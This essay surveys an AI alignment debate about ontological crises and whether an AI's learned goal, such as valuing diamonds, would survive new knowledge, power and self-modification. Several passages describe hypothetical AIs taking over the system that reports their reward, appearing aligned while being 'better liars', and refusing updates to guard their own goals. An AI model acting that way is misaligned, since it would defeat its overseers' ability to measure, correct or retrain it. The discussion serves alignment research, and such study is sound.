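Another commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans* thought that Dai had exaggerated the difficulty. Let w be the physical state of the world, m(w) the everyday picture a mind forms of it, and v the value the mind gives to that picture. Then

v(m(w))

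already gives a value to physical states, so a desire about everyday objects was about the physical world all along. A machine could keep its goal by remembering how it used to form its picture.

This answer preserves all the mind's mistakes, because m includes them. If a machine once confused cubic zirconia with diamond, v(m(w)) would always give the two the same value. The old picture may also not cover new situations. Suppose ten people believe in giving everyone an equal vote, and one of them makes 90 copies of herself. If the copies count, she and they have 91 of the 100 votes. The rule worked well when nobody could copy herself, but it doesn't settle whether the copies should count. Dai expected the human approach to break down in a future with many such copies or merged minds.

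He also took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, in which case nihilism might be the right response. One commenter had spent about two weeks depressed after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then recovered when he realised that he still cared about things because that was how his brain worked. Another thought the problem was too many translations rather than none, since many different goals would keep the robot collecting change in its owner's house but have it do different things elsewhere.

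### Why attachments might fail as power grows

The commenter who proposed extensional specification, which uses examples to pick out a concept, thought people succeed because they are the easy case. He suggested that when someone's ideas change, she takes the cases she is sure about and looks for something in her new ontology that fits them all. This works well near the examples, but he doubted it would keep working in a mind with very strange concepts.

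In our ancestors' experience, death had three features that always came together: the person's heart had stopped, she would never think again, and she could no longer do anything to anyone. People therefore saw only two combinations, all three features or none. If technology can separate the features, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, and the old examples don't show which of the other six count as death. With ten features, there would be 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 unsettled combinations. Ventilators have already produced one of the six, a patient whose brain has died but whose heart still beats, and doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether to call that death.

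An agent with more control over its surroundings can produce more of these combinations, because it can get one feature without the others. A critic of Turner and Pope gave the example of contraception, which let people satisfy one of two previously bundled desires, for sex and for children, without the other. The critic argued that people can easily say afterwards that they kept their "true values", because they give that name to whatever they kept. People surveyed before contraception would probably have given mixed answers about which part mattered. Turner replied that different past rewards had produced the two desires, so contraception didn't corrupt either of them.

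Commenters on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares's reply to Turner, argued about what has happened to the desire for children. One pointed out that richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children and spend more on other things, including pets. If women have 1.4 children on average and about 2.1 are needed to keep the population steady, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. After ten generations, the population would be less than 2% of its original size. Another commenter answered that some people still want large families and have them, despite contraception and education.

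Contraception has changed how many children people have much more than how they feel about the children they have. This is some evidence that attachments to particular individuals would survive greater knowledge and power. But the goal of making diamonds is more like the goal of having many children, which people have often ranked below other goals.

The same critic imagined an AI that runs a company and receives its reward from the share price. While it is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the system that reports the price. Turner objected that an AI trained on a reward need not want the reward. If it had come to want a thriving company, faking the share price would not help it get one, and greater power would only reveal what it had wanted from the start.

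Neither example involves a new theory of the world. Pärnpuu and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong nevertheless concluded independently that such cases are ontological crises, because the regularities that an agent's concepts relied on have disappeared. Armstrong also ranked the possible results by danger. He thought an AI that could no longer make sense of the world would be harmless, which would apply to Dai's robot, since it crashed. He thought the greatest danger was an AI whose goal had picked up many random errors, because people would find the change hard to detect.

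A more capable mind might also be able to rewrite itself, which people can't do. The critic who gave the contraception example also suggested that human values seem stable only because humans are so limited. Turner asked whether anyone would expect him to take a pill that made him want almost nothing he wants now, if he could choose from pills that gave him any values he liked. He probably wouldn't, but he might remove some desires. A commenter on Soares's post said that he wants ice cream whenever he sees it, but doesn't think eating it is morally valuable, and treats the urge as a quirk to plan around. An AI that learned more about itself might come to see its desire for diamonds the same way.

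### Birds and aircraft

A defender of Turner and Pope's argument answered the claim that human mechanisms won't scale by comparing birds with aircraft. No bird can lift a ton, but large aircraft can lift hundreds of tons using aerodynamic principles that also apply to birds. He said that until researchers know how people come to care about one another, they can't know how far the principles behind that care would extend.

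The history of aviation supports him only partly. Designers kept the principle of lift but eventually dropped most other features of birds. Inventors who tried to copy flapping wings failed, sometimes fatally. According to *Mechanics of Bird Flight*, inventors succeeded by separating the two jobs that flapping does, using fixed wings for lift and a propeller for thrust. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* points out that no bird has anything like a propeller, and that until near the end of the First World War, nearly all aircraft had wings with a bird-like cross-section, which were too thin to contain strong supports.

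Turner wants to do the same with people by learning the principles behind their values without copying the brain in detail. The critic who discussed contraception thought the procedure people use to extend their values might be more useful than its origins. He compared it with arithmetic. People can recognise up to about five objects at a glance, but the method they invented for addition works for numbers of any size.

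Either approach could work, but nobody yet knows which parts of human learning attach people to real objects and which are incidental. The makers of a mind more powerful than themselves also might not get a chance to learn from a failure and try again.

### The best person in a thousand

Another sceptic thought that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power. People often treat animals badly, and someone who had always been able to destroy anyone who opposed him would probably not care much about others. A defender agreed about such a tyrant, but pointed out that many parents love their children and many people care deeply about animals, so it is possible to care about someone much weaker.

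The defender who compared people with birds thought this variation was a reason for optimism. Choosing the most caring person in a thousand requires only about ten bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates:

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97.

Selecting one person from a thousand takes only about ten halvings. He argued that if so little selection can find someone much kinder than average, whatever makes people kind could probably become stronger. If it had already reached its limit, people would hardly differ in kindness.

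The argument shows that typical human kindness is not the maximum, but selecting for more of it soon brings diminishing returns. If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest person in a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the kindest in a million about 4.9. Doubling the selection from ten bits (one in a thousand) to twenty (one in a million) therefore increases the gain by only about half. The defender hoped to do better by understanding what causes the variation and strengthening those causes directly.

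Selection also depends on how well anyone can measure kindness. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with real kindness, the top scorer among a thousand people will on average be only about 1.6 standard deviations kinder than the mean. One commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* suggested training a million AIs with different rewards and studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, but worried that the ones that seemed best might just be better liars. Even an accurate test of how much someone cares now wouldn't show whether she would still care after becoming vastly more powerful.

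### An agent that guards its own goal

Turner expects the desire for diamonds to last mainly because an agent ruled by it would reject changes that led to fewer diamonds. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he also lists some advantages that such an AI would have over people. It could read and edit its own connections, so it could find its concept of a diamond more easily than a human engineer could. Its successors would be modified versions of itself, not minds with an unfamiliar design. It could also refuse any update whose effects it couldn't understand.

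These advantages would help most against sudden changes. Suppose each of a thousand updates weakens the desire by 0.1%, too little to notice. The desire would end up at about 37% of its original strength (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An AI that compared each version only with the one before might miss this, but one that kept the original for comparison would not.

A new physics is harder for an AI to refuse, because staying ignorant of it would probably mean making fewer diamonds. The AI could keep its old world model alongside the new one and check that both classify the same stones as diamonds, much as Dai thinks people keep their everyday picture of the world. This check wouldn't work for anything that only the new model could describe.

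### What does "near a diamond" mean to a program on many servers?

Turner left open whether his AI's desire to be near diamonds would still work once it learned that it was a program running on many computers and not a robot.

Suppose the program runs in Oregon and Ireland and controls a robot in Kenya that is holding a diamond.

| What "near" means | Is the diamond near? | What the AI might do |
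|---|---|---|
| Near the robot | Yes | Keep the robot beside diamonds |
| Near the computers | No | Ship diamonds to Oregon and Ireland |
| In view of its camera | Yes | Point the camera at diamonds |
| Nothing | No answer | Drop the desire |

The AI's training can't settle this. As far as the data showed, the AI's body, camera and mind were all in the same place, so being near one meant being near all of them.

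People might choose the robot. In a 1978 story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, surgeons put the narrator's brain in a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to his body. He looks at his brain and tries to think of himself as being in the vat, but can't. Choosing the robot works only while there is one body, though. If the AI controlled a thousand robots at once, it would face the same difficulty the voters had with the woman who copied herself.

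The problem comes from the AI's concept of itself rather than its concept of diamonds. Dai noticed that a person can be selfish by treating the item labelled "self" in her world model differently from everything else, whereas a machine that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself. A desire for more diamonds to exist doesn't mention the agent, so this discovery would not change it. Turner's AI wants more diamonds to exist and also wants to be near them, so it could lose the second desire and still make diamonds. Turner expected that more thought would answer his question. This difference between the two desires gives designers a reason to reward the AI for making diamonds rather than for approaching them, as Wentworth recommended for other reasons.

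### What would each side have to show?

One sceptic said that many researchers had already considered how people come to care about one another, and had concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't scale. Turner and Pope's side replied that hardly anyone can describe those mechanisms step by step, so it is too early to conclude that they wouldn't scale. It is also too early to conclude that they would. Pärnpuu sees no reason why an artificial system couldn't deal with ontological shifts, since the human brain deals with so many. But the brain has never had to do so with knowledge or power far beyond a human's.

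To support the strongest conclusion, defenders of the argument could train an agent to want something, stop the rewards, and then make it replace the concepts it had used to recognise that thing. They would have to show that it still pursued the same thing. They would also have to give it new powers to obtain a proxy without the real object, in ways its training had not covered.

Sceptics would have to find an agent that really wanted the intended object and show that greater knowledge or power changed what it pursued. The agent that ran past the coin doesn't qualify, because it had probably never learned to want the coin. Researchers could try both experiments now with small networks in mazes, but these agents would be much weaker than the people testing them.
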